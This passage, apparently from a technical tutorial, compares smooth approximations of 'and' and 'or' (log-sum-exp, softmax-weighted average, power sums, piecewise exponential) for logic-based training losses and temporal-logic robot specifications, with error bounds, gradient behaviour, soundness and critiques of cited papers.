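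An identity explains why the average beats the corrected form. Let L be the plain log-sum-exp "and". From the definition of the weights, log wᵢ = −p aᵢ + pL, so aᵢ = L − (1/p) log wᵢ. Averaging both sides with the weights gives

S = L + H/p, where H = −Σ wᵢ log wᵢ.

H is the entropy of the weights, which lies between 0 (all the weight on one operand) and log n (equal weights). The corrected form always adds the full log(n)/p to L, while the weighted average adds only H/p. From smallest to largest, the results are therefore always plain log-sum-exp (0.169 in the example), the exact minimum (0.2), the weighted average (0.227) and corrected log-sum-exp (0.279). Since L is at most m, the identity also proves the bound m ≤ S ≤ m + log(n)/p. The largest possible gap between S and m is smaller, about 0.28/p for two operands and 0.46/p for three. By symmetry, the "or" lies below M by at most the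 same amounts.

Gilpin and colleagues use this average for "or", alongside log-sum-exp for "and", so that both connectives err downwards. They prove a different bound for it,

M − S ≤ (M − m) / (1 + exp(p(M − a′))/(n − 1)),

where a′ is the second-largest score. When the largest score stands well clear of the rest, this is far tighter than log(n)/p. For a disjunction of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 at p = 10, it limits the error to 0.0015, against 0.110. When the top two scores tie, it is useless. For 1.0, 1.0 and 0.2 it allows an error of 0.53 at every hardness, although the true error at p = 10 is about 0.0001. The hardness that Gilpin and colleagues derive from it for a given accuracy also grows without limit as the top two scores approach each other. The bound from the entropy identity fills that gap: a hardness of log(n)/ε keeps the error within ε whatever the scores.

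### When improving a conjunct lowers the conjunction

The weighted average has a serious defect, and it lies in the gradient. Raising aᵢ changes the result in two ways. It raises the i-th term of the average directly, at the rate wᵢ. It also shifts weight away from that operand and towards the others, at the rate p wᵢ(aᵢ − S). Together,

∂S/∂aᵢ = wᵢ [1 − p(aᵢ − S)].

The bracket is negative when aᵢ exceeds S + 1/p, so making a conjunct truer beyond that point lowers the score of the conjunction. In the example, the threshold is 0.327, and the three derivatives are 0.929, 0.073 and −0.002. For "or", the sign in the bracket changes, so making a disjunct truer while it is below S − 1/p lowers the score of the disjunction.

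The effect appears with just two operands. With p = 10 and one score fixed at 0.2, raising the other from 0.2 to 0.328 increases the conjunction from 0.2 to 0.228. Raising it further lowers the conjunction, which drops to 0.207 when the second score reaches 0.6.

In the coat picture, for example, the coat's margins over the boot, the sneaker and the sandal are −0.6, 0.8 and 2.5. At p = 1, the corresponding derivatives are about 1.06, −0.005 and −0.06. Training will mostly push the boot logit down, as it should, but it will also push the sandal logit up slightly.

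The damage is limited because, with two operands, the derivative never falls below about −0.1, whatever the hardness, and it is tiny for operands far above the minimum. The pull also stops once the strong conjunct has come down to S + 1/p. If S is positive, that level still satisfies the specification, and the network has lost only spare margin. If S is below −1/p, the level is negative, and the gradient pulls a satisfied conjunct towards violation. With scores of −0.6 and 0.1 at p = 10, the derivative for the second is about −0.005. This is small compared with the derivative for the first, but it has the wrong sign, whereas the derivatives of log-sum-exp are never negative.

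### Evidence from reinforcement learning and rule learning

This problem takes another form in reinforcement learning, where many algorithms estimate the value of a situation from the value of the best action in the next one, and repeat the calculation until the estimates settle. The weighted average, called the Boltzmann operator in this field, is a common substitute for the maximum over actions. The estimates are sure to settle if the substitute is a non-expansion, meaning that when no input changes by more than δ, the output does not either. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the Boltzmann operator lacks this property and give the first published example in which it leads to two different stable answers. In that example, which has only two states, a standard learning algorithm run at a hardness of 16.55 moved between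 the two answers and never settled.

They then generated 200 random decision problems. With the weighted average, the calculation failed to finish within 1,000 rounds on 8 of them, and 3 had more than one stable answer. Their replacement, mellowmax, is mean-corrected log-sum-exp. With mellowmax, neither problem occurred, and the average number of rounds fell from 232 to 201.

The weighted average is unstable because its derivatives can be negative. Adding a constant to every score raises the average by the same constant, so the derivatives always sum to 1. If none is negative, the output can't change by more than the largest change in any input, which makes the function a non-expansion. If one is negative, the others sum to more than 1, and some small change in the inputs produces a larger change in the output. Log-sum-exp, corrected or not, has only positive derivatives, so it is a non-expansion.

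*Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) defended the weighted average on practical grounds. It replaced the maximum with this average in the training targets of deep Q-networks, a standard method for learning to play Atari games, and reported generally higher scores and faster learning. Mellowmax also beat the maximum there, so the experiment supports softening more than this particular formula. It also shows that a known theoretical fault need not ruin results. Logical losses share the problem of the wrong sign in the gradient, but the worry about repeated calculation applies to them only in part. A program evaluates the loss afresh at each training step and does not feed a connective's output back into itself until it settles.

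The recent case for the weighted average comes from inductive logic programming, where a program uses examples to learn readable rules such as "X is a grandparent of Z if X is the mother of Y and Y is the father of Z". In *ANDRE*, Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026) train a network that determines whether a rule should include each candidate condition, include its negation or leave it out. An omitted condition gets the truth value 1, which leaves an ordinary logical "and" unchanged. The network combines a rule's conditions with the weighted-average "and", and several rules for the same conclusion with the matching "or". After each connective, a steep S-shaped function pushes the result towards 0 or 1.

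On synthetic data in which every condition had a random truth value between 0 and 1, the system reached a mean accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.76 for a version with product connectives. Sharifi and colleagues attribute the gap to the product's vanishing gradients. The experiment shows that the average is better than the product for this task, but not whether it is better than the other smooth formulas, because they did not test log-sum-exp.

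The paper makes two mistakes in its theoretical argument. It treats the product "or", 1 − Π(1 − aᵢ), as an underestimate of the maximum, but it is an overestimate. For example, two disjuncts at 0.5 give 0.75. The paper also argues that, at a high enough hardness, the weighted "and" is always closer to the minimum than the product is, provided the operands are not all equal to 1. This fails when all operands but one equal 1, because the product is then exactly the minimum. Conditions of 0.5 and 1 have a product of 0.5, while their weighted average at p = 10 is 0.503. ANDRE gives omitted conditions the value 1, so this exception covers every rule with a single remaining condition. In the cases where the argument holds, it relies only on convergence to the minimum, a property log-sum-exp also has.

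The average does have two advantages for a system like ANDRE, since it keeps truth values between 0 and 1 and returns the common value when all operands agree. Mean-corrected log-sum-exp also has both properties and never has negative gradients, but it is less accurate at the same hardness. On truth values between 0 and 1, the average is monotone if p is at most 1, because no operand can then exceed S by more than 1/p. However, at such low hardness the average is close to a plain mean.

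### Power sums and power means

For positive scores, powers can take the place of exponentials. The power sum, or p-sum, is

"and": S = (Σ aᵢ⁻ᵖ)^(−1/p)

"or": S = (Σ aᵢᵖ)^(1/p).

The power mean divides the sum by n before taking the root. Since aᵢᵖ = exp(p log aᵢ), we can compute the p-sum by taking the logarithm of every score, applying log-sum-exp and exponentiating the result. The same steps with the corrected version of log-sum-exp give the power mean.

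An error of at most log(n)/p in the logarithm of the score changes the score by a factor of at most n^(1/p), so the "and" satisfies m/n^(1/p) ≤ S ≤ m for the p-sum and m ≤ S ≤ m·n^(1/p) for the power mean. For "or", the p-sum is at least M and the power mean is at most M, and both are within the same factor of M. With three operands at p = 10, the factor is 1.116. For "and" in the example, the p-sum is 0.1997 and the power mean is 0.223.

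The derivative of the p-sum "and" is (S/aᵢ)^(p+1), and the power mean multiplies it by n^(1/p). In the example, the p-sum's derivatives are 0.981, 0.011 and practically 0. They are more lopsided than those of log-sum-exp at the same p because they depend on the ratios between scores. A score of 0.3 is only 0.1 above 0.2, but it is 50% larger. If a change of units doubles every score, the p-sum doubles and its gradient stays the same, whereas log-sum-exp becomes harder.

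Both forms are strictly monotone on positive scores. Only the p-sum is associative, for the same reasons as on the exponential scale. Neither form works on ordinary margins, which can be negative. An even power treats −0.2 the same as 0.2, while an odd power makes the two cancel, so the "and" divides by zero. Self-duality under a change of sign therefore has no meaning for either form.

Power sums fit better where the numbers cannot be negative, as with penalties. An "and" of penalties should approach the largest penalty, so it uses the power sum with a positive exponent p, which at p = 1 is DL2's sum. On the coat picture with the sneaker logit raised to 4.3, the penalties 0, 0.3 and 0.6 combine to 0.9 at p = 1 and to 0.6001 at p = 10. As in DL2, satisfied comparisons get no gradient.

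Yager's fuzzy connectives use p-sums cut off at 1. "Or" is the cut-off p-sum of the truth values, and "and" is 1 minus the cut-off p-sum of the shortfalls 1 − aᵢ, so the two are dual under the fuzzy "not". For truth values 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, the Yager "and" at r = 10 is 0.181, with derivatives 0.810, 0.244 and 0. The cut-off can remove the gradient where training needs it most. At the same r, two conjuncts at 0.05 push the sum of powers past 1, so the conjunction is 0 and has no gradient.

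As p approaches 0, a power mean becomes the geometric mean. The arithmetic-geometric score of 2019 uses this limit when all operands are positive, adding 1 to each score before taking the mean and subtracting 1 afterwards. For the example, it gives 0.461, more than twice the minimum, and it has no hardness parameter to bring the result closer to the minimum. This helps explain why Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that it rewards large improvements in single conjuncts too much.

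### The piecewise exponential formula

To make their "and" scale with its operands, as a power mean does, Varnai and Dimarogonas measure each operand's distance from the minimum in units of the minimum itself, rᵢ = (aᵢ − m)/m. With a parameter ν for the hardness, the formula is:

- If m > 0, S = Σ aᵢ exp(−ν rᵢ) / Σ exp(−ν rᵢ).
- If m < 0, S = Σ m exp(rᵢ) exp(ν rᵢ) / Σ exp(ν rᵢ).
- If m = 0, S = 0.

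When the conjunction fails, m is negative, and a large positive operand could pull a plain average above 0. The second line prevents this by replacing each score with m exp(rᵢ), which is always negative and lies between m and the score. Changing all the signs gives the "or", so the pair is self-dual. The "or" sets rᵢ = (aᵢ − M)/M and uses the second line with M in place of m when M is positive, and the first line when M is negative.

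For a positive minimum, the formula is the softmax-weighted average with hardness p = ν/m. Setting ν = 2 in the example reproduces p = 10 and the same value, 0.227. The earlier bound then becomes

m ≤ S ≤ m + |m| log(n)/ν.

The bound also holds when the minimum m is negative. Let tᵢ = −rᵢ, which is at least 0. The error is |m| times the average of 1 − exp(−tᵢ), with weights proportional to exp(−ν tᵢ). Since 1 − exp(−t) is at most t, the error is at most |m| times the weighted average of the tᵢ. That average is at most log(n)/ν by the entropy identity, so the error is at most |m| log(n)/ν, which approaches 0 as m does. Affeldt and colleagues have proved in Rocq that the conjunction converges to the minimum as ν grows.

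The gradient needs care, because m appears in every term. For an operand other than the minimum, with vᵢ as its normalised weight, the derivative is

- vᵢ [1 − (ν/m)(aᵢ − S)] if m > 0,
- vᵢ [(1 + ν) exp(rᵢ) − ν S/m] if m < 0.

The derivative with respect to the minimum follows from scaling. Doubling every score doubles S, so the products of each score and its derivative must add up to S. With ν = 2, the derivatives in the example are 1.034, 0.073 and −0.002. The value of S matches the weighted average, but its derivative with respect to the minimum is larger than the average's 0.929, because raising the minimum also softens the formula. Varnai and Dimarogonas omit part of the numerator in the derivative they print for m < 0. For two equal scores, their version gives (2 + ν)/4, which is 1.25 at ν = 3, where the correct value is 1/2.

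Negative gradients also cause the rise and fall that Varnai and Dimarogonas proved unavoidable when the minimum is negative. With one score held at −1 and ν = 3, the conjunction peaks at about −0.923 when the other score is near −0.63, then falls to −0.970 as that score rises to 0.

Because its hardness varies with m, the piecewise formula treats a specification in metres the same as one in millimetres. But when m is 0.01 and ν is 3, the effective hardness is 300, and the formula is practically the exact minimum, so the shadowing problem returns at the border between violation and satisfaction. When m is 10, the effective hardness is only 0.3, and the formula barely distinguishes between well-satisfied conjuncts. Flinkow and colleagues compared the gradients of this formula and log-sum-exp with that of the exact connective, setting both parameters to 2, and found that the piecewise formula's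 gradient differed much more from the exact one.

### Matching the formula to the need

The first table gives the results for 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The hardness is 10 in every row except the last, where ν = 2. The bounds are for "and".

| Formula | "and" | "or" | Gradient of "and" | Error of "and" | Monotone | Associative | Self-dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | 0.169 | 1.0001 | 0.731, 0.269, 0.0002 | up to log(n)/p too low | yes | yes | yes |
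| Mean-corrected log-sum-exp | 0.279 | 0.890 | 0.731, 0.269, 0.0002 | up to log(n)/p too high | yes | no | yes |
| Softmax-weighted average | 0.227 | 0.999 | 0.929, 0.073, −0.002 | up to log(n)/p too high | no | no | yes |
| Power sum | 0.1997 | 1.000 | 0.981, 0.011, about 0 | up to a factor n^(1/p) too low | yes | yes | undefined |
| Power mean | 0.223 | 0.896 | 1.095, 0.013, about 0 | up to a factor n^(1/p) too high | yes | no | undefined |
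| Piecewise exponential | 0.227 | 0.838 | 1.034, 0.073, −0.002 | up to \|m\| log(n)/ν too high | no | no | yes |

For a loss built from ordinary margins, log-sum-exp is the sensible default. Its gradient always has the right sign, and an engineer can regroup a specification without changing its score. Its main drawback is that its "or" overestimates the maximum. Two alternatives fix this. For a disjunction of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, the weighted average that Gilpin and colleagues use gives 0.999, while the corrected log-sum-exp of Rabiee and Hoagg gives 0.890. The weighted average is far more accurate, but the corrected log-sum-exp never lowers the score when an input improves. That makes it the safer choice for training, where the gradient matters more than the value. Raising the hardness also reduces its error, but worsens the gradient by an amount that depends on the setting of p.

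| Need | Formula | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A gradient that reaches every operand with the right sign, and free regrouping | Log-sum-exp for both connectives | "or" scores too high |
| Both connectives must err downwards | Log-sum-exp for "and", mean-corrected log-sum-exp for "or" | Not self-dual, so every "not" must move to the atoms first |
| The result must stay between the smallest and largest operand, as with log truth values | Mean-corrected log-sum-exp | "and" scores too high, and grouping matters |
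| A close value at moderate hardness, as in a reported score | Softmax-weighted average | Negative gradients for operands far from the result |
| Positive scores or penalties whose units may change | Power sum, or power mean if equal operands should return their own value | No negative scores |
| The sign must match the exact score at every hardness, in any units | Piecewise exponential | Negative gradients, and almost no softening near 0 |

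## Working out when a soft pass is a real pass

Suppose the dice network gives both the one and the six a logit of −0.05. It predicts neither face, so "one or six" is false, and the exact maximum is −0.05. Log-sum-exp at p = 10 gives

(1/10) log(2 · exp(−0.5)) = (0.693 − 0.5)/10 ≈ +0.019.

The loss is −0.019, and a program that takes a negative loss as success reports that the network meets the specification.

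The error is harmless if training keeps lowering the loss, because both logits will continue to rise past the border. It matters when 0 is used as a cutoff. A program may stop training at 0, or clip the loss there so that satisfied formulas get no gradient. It may also discard a picture from the adversarial search because its score is positive. In robotics, a controller may accept any move that keeps the score above 0.

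### Convergence is not a guarantee

At p = 14, the two disjuncts score −0.0005, which has the right sign. But two disjuncts that are both at −0.04 score about +0.01. For any finite p, two tied disjuncts falsely pass if they lie between −log(2)/p and 0, though this range narrows as p increases.

A soft score is sound if a positive value guarantees that the specification is satisfied at the hardness p in use. It is asymptotically complete if it comes arbitrarily close to the exact score as p grows. Log-sum-exp is asymptotically complete but not sound. If an input's exact score is not 0, a high enough p gives the soft score the right sign, but the p required depends on how close the exact score is to 0, so no single p works for every input. A theorem about the limit therefore doesn't guarantee that a positive score at p = 10 is a real pass.

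Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023), in *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, add a third property, reverse-soundness, which means that a negative score guarantees a violation. A score that uses log-sum-exp for both connectives is neither sound nor reverse-sound, because its "and" underestimates the minimum and its "or" overestimates the maximum.

Papers define "complete" differently. Welikala and colleagues call a score complete if it is both sound and reverse-sound, whereas Gilpin and colleagues use the word for the converse of soundness alone. They also point out that completeness is a property of the score, not the search. An optimiser can fail to find a satisfying solution even with a complete score.

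### Adding up the error of a whole formula

The error bounds for single connectives combine into one bound for a whole formula, provided that every "not" stands directly in front of an atom. A "not" further out would turn an underestimate into an overestimate. Familiar rules move each "not" inward: "not (A and B)" becomes "not A, or not B", and "not always A" becomes "eventually not A". Gilpin and colleagues note that any STL formula can be rewritten this way and that its length grows only linearly. The result is usually called negation normal form. Gilpin and colleagues call it disjunctive normal form, but logicians use that name for an "or" of "ands", which can be exponentially longer.

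Let the error be the soft score minus the exact score, and suppose that it lies between −D and +U. With log-sum-exp for both connectives, D and U follow from three rules:

- For an atom, negated or not, D = 0 and U = 0.
- For an "and" of n parts, D is the largest D among the parts plus log(n)/p, and U is the largest U among the parts.
- For an "or" of m parts, D is the largest D among the parts, and U is the largest U among the parts plus log(m)/p.

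The proof for "and" has two steps. The first step replaces each part's exact score with its soft score but keeps the exact minimum. If no part's score falls by more than D or rises by more than U, the minimum doesn't either. The second step replaces the exact minimum with log-sum-exp, which lowers the result by at most log(n)/p and never raises it. The proof for "or" is the same except that it uses the maximum, and log-sum-exp raises the result by at most log(n)/p and never lowers it.

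The same rules cover "always" and "eventually", which have one part per time step. The operator "A until B" requires B to hold at some step and A to hold at every step up to then. Over 20 steps, it is an "or" of 20 parts, one for each step at which B could hold. Each part is an "and" of B at that step and a nested "and" of A over up to 20 steps, so at p = 10 the operator's error lies between −0.37 and +0.30.

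These rules are a version of the interval calculus of Welikala and colleagues, who subtract in the other order, so their intervals have the opposite signs. Because the rules take the largest error among the parts, errors add up only along a path from the outermost connective down to an atom, not across parallel branches. The bound is the largest total error along any such path.

*A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) gives an earlier bound that adds log(n)/p for every minimum and log(m)/p for every maximum. The paper proves it for a maximum of minimums of maximums, where every path passes through the same three layers and the two methods agree. When a formula has unequal branches, summing over all connectives gives a wider bound than necessary.

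In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, a simulated car must reach a square goal at some point during 200 steps and always stay clear of a round obstacle. The specification is an "and" of two branches. The goal branch is an "eventually" over the 200 steps, applied to an "and" of four inequalities, one for each side of the square. The obstacle branch is an "always" over the same 200 steps. At the hardness of 9 that they used for their main results, the obstacle path gives D = (log 2 + log 200)/9 ≈ 0.67 and the goal path gives 0.23. Taking the larger path value gives a bound of 0.67, while summing over all the "ands" would give 0.82. Both methods give U = log(200)/9 ≈ 0.59.

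Welikala and colleagues also allow for noise in the atoms. If a sensor measures each margin to within ε, the atoms start with D = U = ε instead of 0. Every path ends in a single atom, so the noise widens the final interval by ε at each end, however many atoms the formula contains.

### A patrol over a hundred steps

Consider a robot that has to keep returning to a charging zone. At each of 100 consecutive steps, it must be true that the robot is in the zone at some point in a window of 20 steps starting there. This is "always over 100 steps, eventually within 20", and its atom scores how far inside the zone the robot is. At p = 10,

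D = log(100)/10 ≈ 0.46 and U = log(20)/10 ≈ 0.30.

The soft score can therefore be up to 0.46 too low or 0.30 too high. A soft score above 0.30 certifies that the robot meets the specification, and one below −0.46 certifies that it does not. Anything in between leaves the question open. (In the notation of STL, "eventually" over the interval from 0 to 20 includes both ends and so covers 21 steps, which changes U only slightly.)

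Ordinary trajectories can reach both ends of this interval. Suppose one robot enters the zone at steps 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, by a margin of 0.4 each time, and is far outside at all other steps. Every window contains one visit, so the exact score is 0.4. But all 100 windows tie, which lowers the soft score by the full 0.46, to −0.06. A second robot stays inside by a margin of 1, except for 20 consecutive steps when it is outside by 0.29. It misses one whole window, so its exact score is −0.29. The 20 tied steps raise that window's soft score by 0.30, and the overall soft score is about +0.01. The soft score therefore ranks the second robot above the first, even though only the first satisfies the rule.

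To keep the error within 0.1 in both directions, the hardness p must be at least log(100)/0.1 ≈ 46. If only false passes matter, log(20)/0.1 ≈ 30 is enough. Welikala and colleagues note that the hardness may differ from level to level, so an engineer could use 46 for "always" and 30 for "eventually". The required hardness grows slowly with the length of the task. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps raises it from 46 to 69 for "always". Each further layer of nesting adds its own logarithm.

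The same paper suggests choosing the connectives and their hardness to make the error interval as narrow as possible. This works for comparing connectives at a fixed hardness, but it cannot set the hardness, because the interval always narrows as p rises. An engineer first has to decide how large an error is acceptable in the application.

### Lowering every "or"

The false passes all come from "or", so one remedy is to subtract the largest possible error, log(m)/p, from every "or" of m parts. This gives mean-corrected log-sum-exp. Rabiee and Hoagg combine it with the plain log-sum-exp "and", which gives a sound score. The two dice logits of −0.05 now score exactly −0.05.

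*Geometric Controller Synthesis for Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic* (Malik, 2026) builds this correction into a compiler. Its language extends STL with weights that can express preferences and with events, such as arriving at a waypoint, that can start the time window for a requirement. The compiler turns each formula into a smooth function of the robot's state, and the controller tries to keep or bring that function's value above 0, so a false pass could cause a collision. Malik argues by induction that the compiled score never exceeds the exact one, and adds as a corollary that some states fail the test even though they satisfy the specification.

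The correction can be much too strict when only one disjunct is true. Suppose the robot is inside the charging zone by 0.2 at one step of a 20-step window and outside it by 2 at the other 19. Plain log-sum-exp at p = 10 gives 0.20, which is correct. The correction still subtracts 0.30, so the window fails at −0.10.

Weights make the correction uneven. Malik's weighted "or" multiplies each exponential by that disjunct's share of the total weight. If the weights are 9 and 1 and the hardness is 3, as in the paper's experiment, the score drops by log(10/9)/3 ≈ 0.04 when only the preferred disjunct contributes, and by log(10)/3 ≈ 0.77 when only the other does. The score still cannot exceed the maximum of the two disjuncts, but many more states fail if they satisfy only the less preferred one.

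The induction has two gaps. The compiler handles "not" by changing the sign of the score. This is exact only for atoms, but the proof treats it as exact for every formula. Take "not (A and B)", where A and B both score 0.05. The formula is false, with an exact score of −0.05. At hardness 3, the soft "and" scores 0.05 − log(2)/3 ≈ −0.18, and changing the sign gives +0.18, a false pass. Moving every "not" to the atoms first removes the problem.

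The other gap is in the language's exclusive "or", which is true when exactly one side holds. The compiler gives it the same formula as an ordinary "or", so when both sides are true and each scores 1, the result is +1, even though the exclusive "or" is false. A correct translation has to write it as "(A or B) and (not A or not B)", as the dice specification does. Malik's robot experiment does not test any of this, because its mission contains no "or".

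The correction can also depend on the scores. Wei, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Barrier-State-Based Safe Navigation in Complex Environments Using Look-Ahead Safety Corridors*, cover the free space along a robot's planned path with a corridor of overlapping convex regions. A position is safe if it lies in the first region, or the second, and so on. Subtracting log(N)/p for N regions shrinks the corridor everywhere, even deep inside a region where no other region matters. They instead subtract H/p, where H is the entropy of the softmax weights. This turns log-sum-exp into the softmax-weighted average. Since H is at most log N, the weighted average accepts every position that the fixed correction accepts, and usually more, but it never accepts a position outside all the regions.

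Even so, a sound score can close a narrow passage. Wei and colleagues therefore check each combined corridor before the robot uses it. The corridor must be in one piece, and the robot's position and the planned path must both score above a small positive threshold. If the check fails, the program places the regions closer together, and if that doesn't help, it shortens the path.

### Averaging the disjuncts

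Gilpin and colleagues prove by induction that their pair, the log-sum-exp "and" with the weighted-average "or", gives a sound score. The soft "or" of some parts is at most the maximum of their soft scores. Each part's soft score is at most its exact score, so that maximum is at most the exact maximum. This second step relies on the exact maximum being monotone, but the proof doesn't require the soft connective to be monotone. It therefore holds even though raising a weak disjunct can lower the weighted average.

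Their second theorem is that the score is asymptotically complete, meaning that for any ε, a high enough hardness keeps it within ε of the exact score. The theorem is true, but the proof needs two repairs. First, it uses a bound for "or" that fails when the top two disjuncts tie. Replacing it with the entropy bound of log(m)/p fixes this. Second, it allows an error of ε at every connective and concludes that the total is at most ε, but errors add up along a path. Dividing ε among the layers fixes this.

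Welikala and colleagues reuse the same bound for "or". Their calculus is meant to give an interval that does not depend on the signal, so that an engineer can choose the hardness in advance. With the weighted average, the interval does depend on the signal, because the bound depends on the gaps between the scores. Using log(m)/p as the bound removes this dependence. The bound can be tightened further, since the largest shortfall for 20 operands is about 1.52/p, roughly half of log(20)/p.

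For the patrol at p = 10, the scores compare as follows.

| Score | Soft minus exact | Robot with every visit on time (exact +0.40) | Robot that misses a window (exact −0.29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | −0.46 to +0.30 | −0.06 | +0.01 |
| Log-sum-exp with each "or" lowered | −0.76 to 0 | −0.36 | −0.29 |
| Log-sum-exp "and", weighted-average "or" | −0.61 to 0 | −0.06 | −0.29 |

Both sound scores correctly fail the second robot, but lowering each "or" still ranks it above the first, because this subtracts the same amount from every window. The weighted average correctly ranks the first robot higher. Neither score passes the punctual robot at this hardness. The weighted average passes it once p exceeds 11.5, and the lowered "or" once p exceeds 19.

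The price, as before, is a gradient with the wrong sign for weak disjuncts.

Gilpin and colleagues tested the combination on a simulated robot that had to avoid an obstacle, visit either of two targets and reach a goal within 11 time steps. Each run started from a random position with random controls, and an optimiser adjusted the controls to raise the soft score at a hardness of 1. The table gives the average exact score of the trajectories the optimiser found.

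| Score optimised | Mean exact score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp "and", weighted-average "or" | 0.174 | 0.128 |
| Log-sum-exp for both | −0.120 | 0.336 |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | −5.467 | 1.240 |

With log-sum-exp for both connectives, the average trajectory violated the specification. This is unsurprising because, by the interval calculus, "eventually, target 1 or target 2" over 11 steps can raise the score by as much as log(22) ≈ 3.1 at p = 1, far more than the margins involved. With about 20 runs each, the gap between the first two rows is too large to attribute to chance. But the experiment used a very low hardness, where the two methods differ most, and its results are averages rather than counts of false passes.

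Although the arithmetic-geometric mean is also sound, it did by far the worst. Soundness means a positive score can be trusted, but it doesn't help an optimiser reach one. Gilpin and colleagues attribute the failure to the score's many local optima and lack of smoothness.

Underestimating the exact score can also be useful. At a hardness of 2, the robot stayed in the target and goal regions for several extra steps, which made the plan less sensitive to disturbances. At a hardness of 10, it went through a narrow tunnel between two obstacles. A score that underestimated more might have ruled out this route, the only one available.

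Swapping the two formulas makes "and" the weighted average and "or" log-sum-exp, so both connectives err upwards. Welikala and colleagues propose this version for falsification, the search for an input that breaks a specification.

| "and" | "or" | A positive score proves satisfaction | A negative score proves violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | Log-sum-exp | no | no |
| Log-sum-exp | Weighted average | yes | no |
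| Weighted average | Log-sum-exp | no | yes |
| Weighted average | Weighted average | no | no |

The search for the worst picture during training is a kind of falsification. If a picture's reverse-sound score is negative, the picture is a real counterexample. Computing a sound score as well gives both a lower and an upper bound on the exact score.

### Demanding a margin

The simplest repair is to change the threshold and keep the formulas. For the patrol, a program would count the specification as satisfied only when the log-sum-exp score exceeds U = 0.30. The program keeps the log-sum-exp gradient and needs only one number from the interval calculus.

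For the patrol, this is the same test as lowering every "or", because subtracting 0.30 from each window's score lowers the whole log-sum-exp score by exactly 0.30. The on-time robot fails under both, and only a trajectory whose exact score exceeds 0.76 is sure to pass.

The two repairs differ when some branches contain an "or" and others do not. In the car task of Li and colleagues, the threshold would be 0.59 because the goal branch has an "eventually" over 200 steps. The car would then also have to stay at least 0.59 clear of the obstacle, although the obstacle branch has no "or" and cannot produce a false pass. Lowering the "or" inside the goal branch does not affect the obstacle branch. A single margin suits formulas whose branches all have similar "ors", but it is stricter than necessary when one branch is much deeper than the rest.

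None of these repairs is strictly necessary for an input that the program has already evaluated. The exact minimum and maximum take no more computation than the soft ones, so a program can train on the soft score and judge the result by the exact score. Li and colleagues did this when they compared hardness settings, recalculating the exact score for every sampled trajectory. The repairs matter when the decision has to depend on the soft score itself, as in a controller that needs a smooth constraint at every moment.

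### What a certificate leaves out

A pass on a sound score guarantees the requirement only for the numbers used to compute the score. For a moving robot, those numbers are positions at separate time steps. In the tunnel experiment of Gilpin and colleagues, the plotted path appears to cut the corners of the obstacles, because the robot is outside them at every sampled moment but not necessarily in between. They recommend shorter time steps or enlarged obstacles. Wei and colleagues face the same limit in space. They keep their regions a safe distance from every obstacle point the sensors have recorded, but state that this alone does not rule out a collision with a part of an obstacle that no point represents.

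A low average loss over many pictures can also hide failures on some of them. Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, trained an agent to patrol two regions of a small grid, where its moves did not always have the intended result. The atoms were either 0 or 1, and the reward came from log-sum-exp with a hardness of 50. In 500 test runs for each setting, the agent met the specification 68% of the time when it had to visit both regions within 2 steps, 82% with 4 steps and 84% with 5.

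The paper also states a theorem that the trained policy's chance of success is within a small log-sum-exp error of the best achievable chance, an error that would be about 0.05 in the 2-step task. The theorem does not hold, because the method drops the logarithm from the soft minimum before averaging over runs. This makes no difference for a single run, since the logarithm preserves order. Over many runs, however, the remaining sum amounts to the expected number of moments at which the requirement fails. Suppose one policy fails at one moment in every run, while another fails at ten moments in a fifth of runs and never in the rest. The first scores better because it averages 1 failure per run instead of 2, even though it never satisfies the specification and the second does so 80% of the time.

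For a classifier, a certificate at one picture extends to nearby outputs. If the clothing specification has a sound score of 0.8 on a picture of a coat, every margin is at least 0.8. Each margin is the difference between two logits, so the specification still holds if no logit moves by more than 0.4. But the score does not limit how far the logits move when the pixels change, so certifying the whole cube still requires a formal verifier.

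## Checking which logical laws survive

"A and (B or C)" means the same as "(A and B) or (A and C)", and with exact minimum and maximum the two formulas have the same score. Log-sum-exp can give them scores of opposite sign. For example, when p = 10, A is −0.05, and B and C are both 1, both formulas are false because A is false. The first scores −0.05, but the second scores about +0.02 and passes. Whether it is safe to rewrite a formula therefore depends on which laws still hold at a finite hardness.

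### The laws that hold

The laws are easiest to check after replacing the scores a and b with x = exp(pa) and y = exp(pb). The soft "or" then becomes x + y, "not" becomes 1/x, and the soft "and" becomes 1/(1/x + 1/y). Each law is now a statement about sums and reciprocals of positive numbers.

At every hardness, log-sum-exp keeps the commutativity, associativity, monotonicity and self-duality of the exact connectives. Self-duality gives De Morgan's laws, so "not (A and B)" has exactly the same score as "not A, or not B". The constants also affect a conjunction as they do in exact logic. "True" has the score +∞, so it adds nothing to the sum of reciprocals and drops out. "False" has the score −∞ and makes the whole conjunction false.

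Log-sum-exp preserves one law that the exact connectives break. "A and not A" should never hold, but its exact score is 0 when A scores 0, and a score of 0 counts as satisfied. Log-sum-exp gives "A and not A" a score of at most −log(2)/p, whatever the score of A, so it never counts as satisfied. It gives "A or not A" a score of at least log(2)/p.

### Repeating a requirement

"A and A" adds 1/x to itself, so its score is a − log(2)/p instead of a. With k copies of A, the score is a − log(k)/p. Repeating A with "or" raises the score above a by the same amounts. So idempotence fails, as it must for any associative and shadow-lifting connective by the impossibility theorem of Varnai and Dimarogonas.

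Repeating a conjunct in a longer list also changes the gradient. Each conjunct's share is proportional to exp(−paᵢ), so a conjunct that appears twice gets double the weight relative to every other. In the coat picture, the margins over the boot, the sneaker and the sandal are −0.6, 0.8 and 2.5. At p = 1, their shares of the gradient are 0.774, 0.191 and 0.035. If the sneaker comparison appears twice, the shares become 0.650, 0.321 and 0.029. Two copies of a conjunct at score a are exactly equivalent to one copy at a − log(2)/p, so repeating a conjunct implicitly tightens its threshold. At p = 1, repeating the sneaker comparison has the same effect as requiring the coat logit to win by an extra 0.69.

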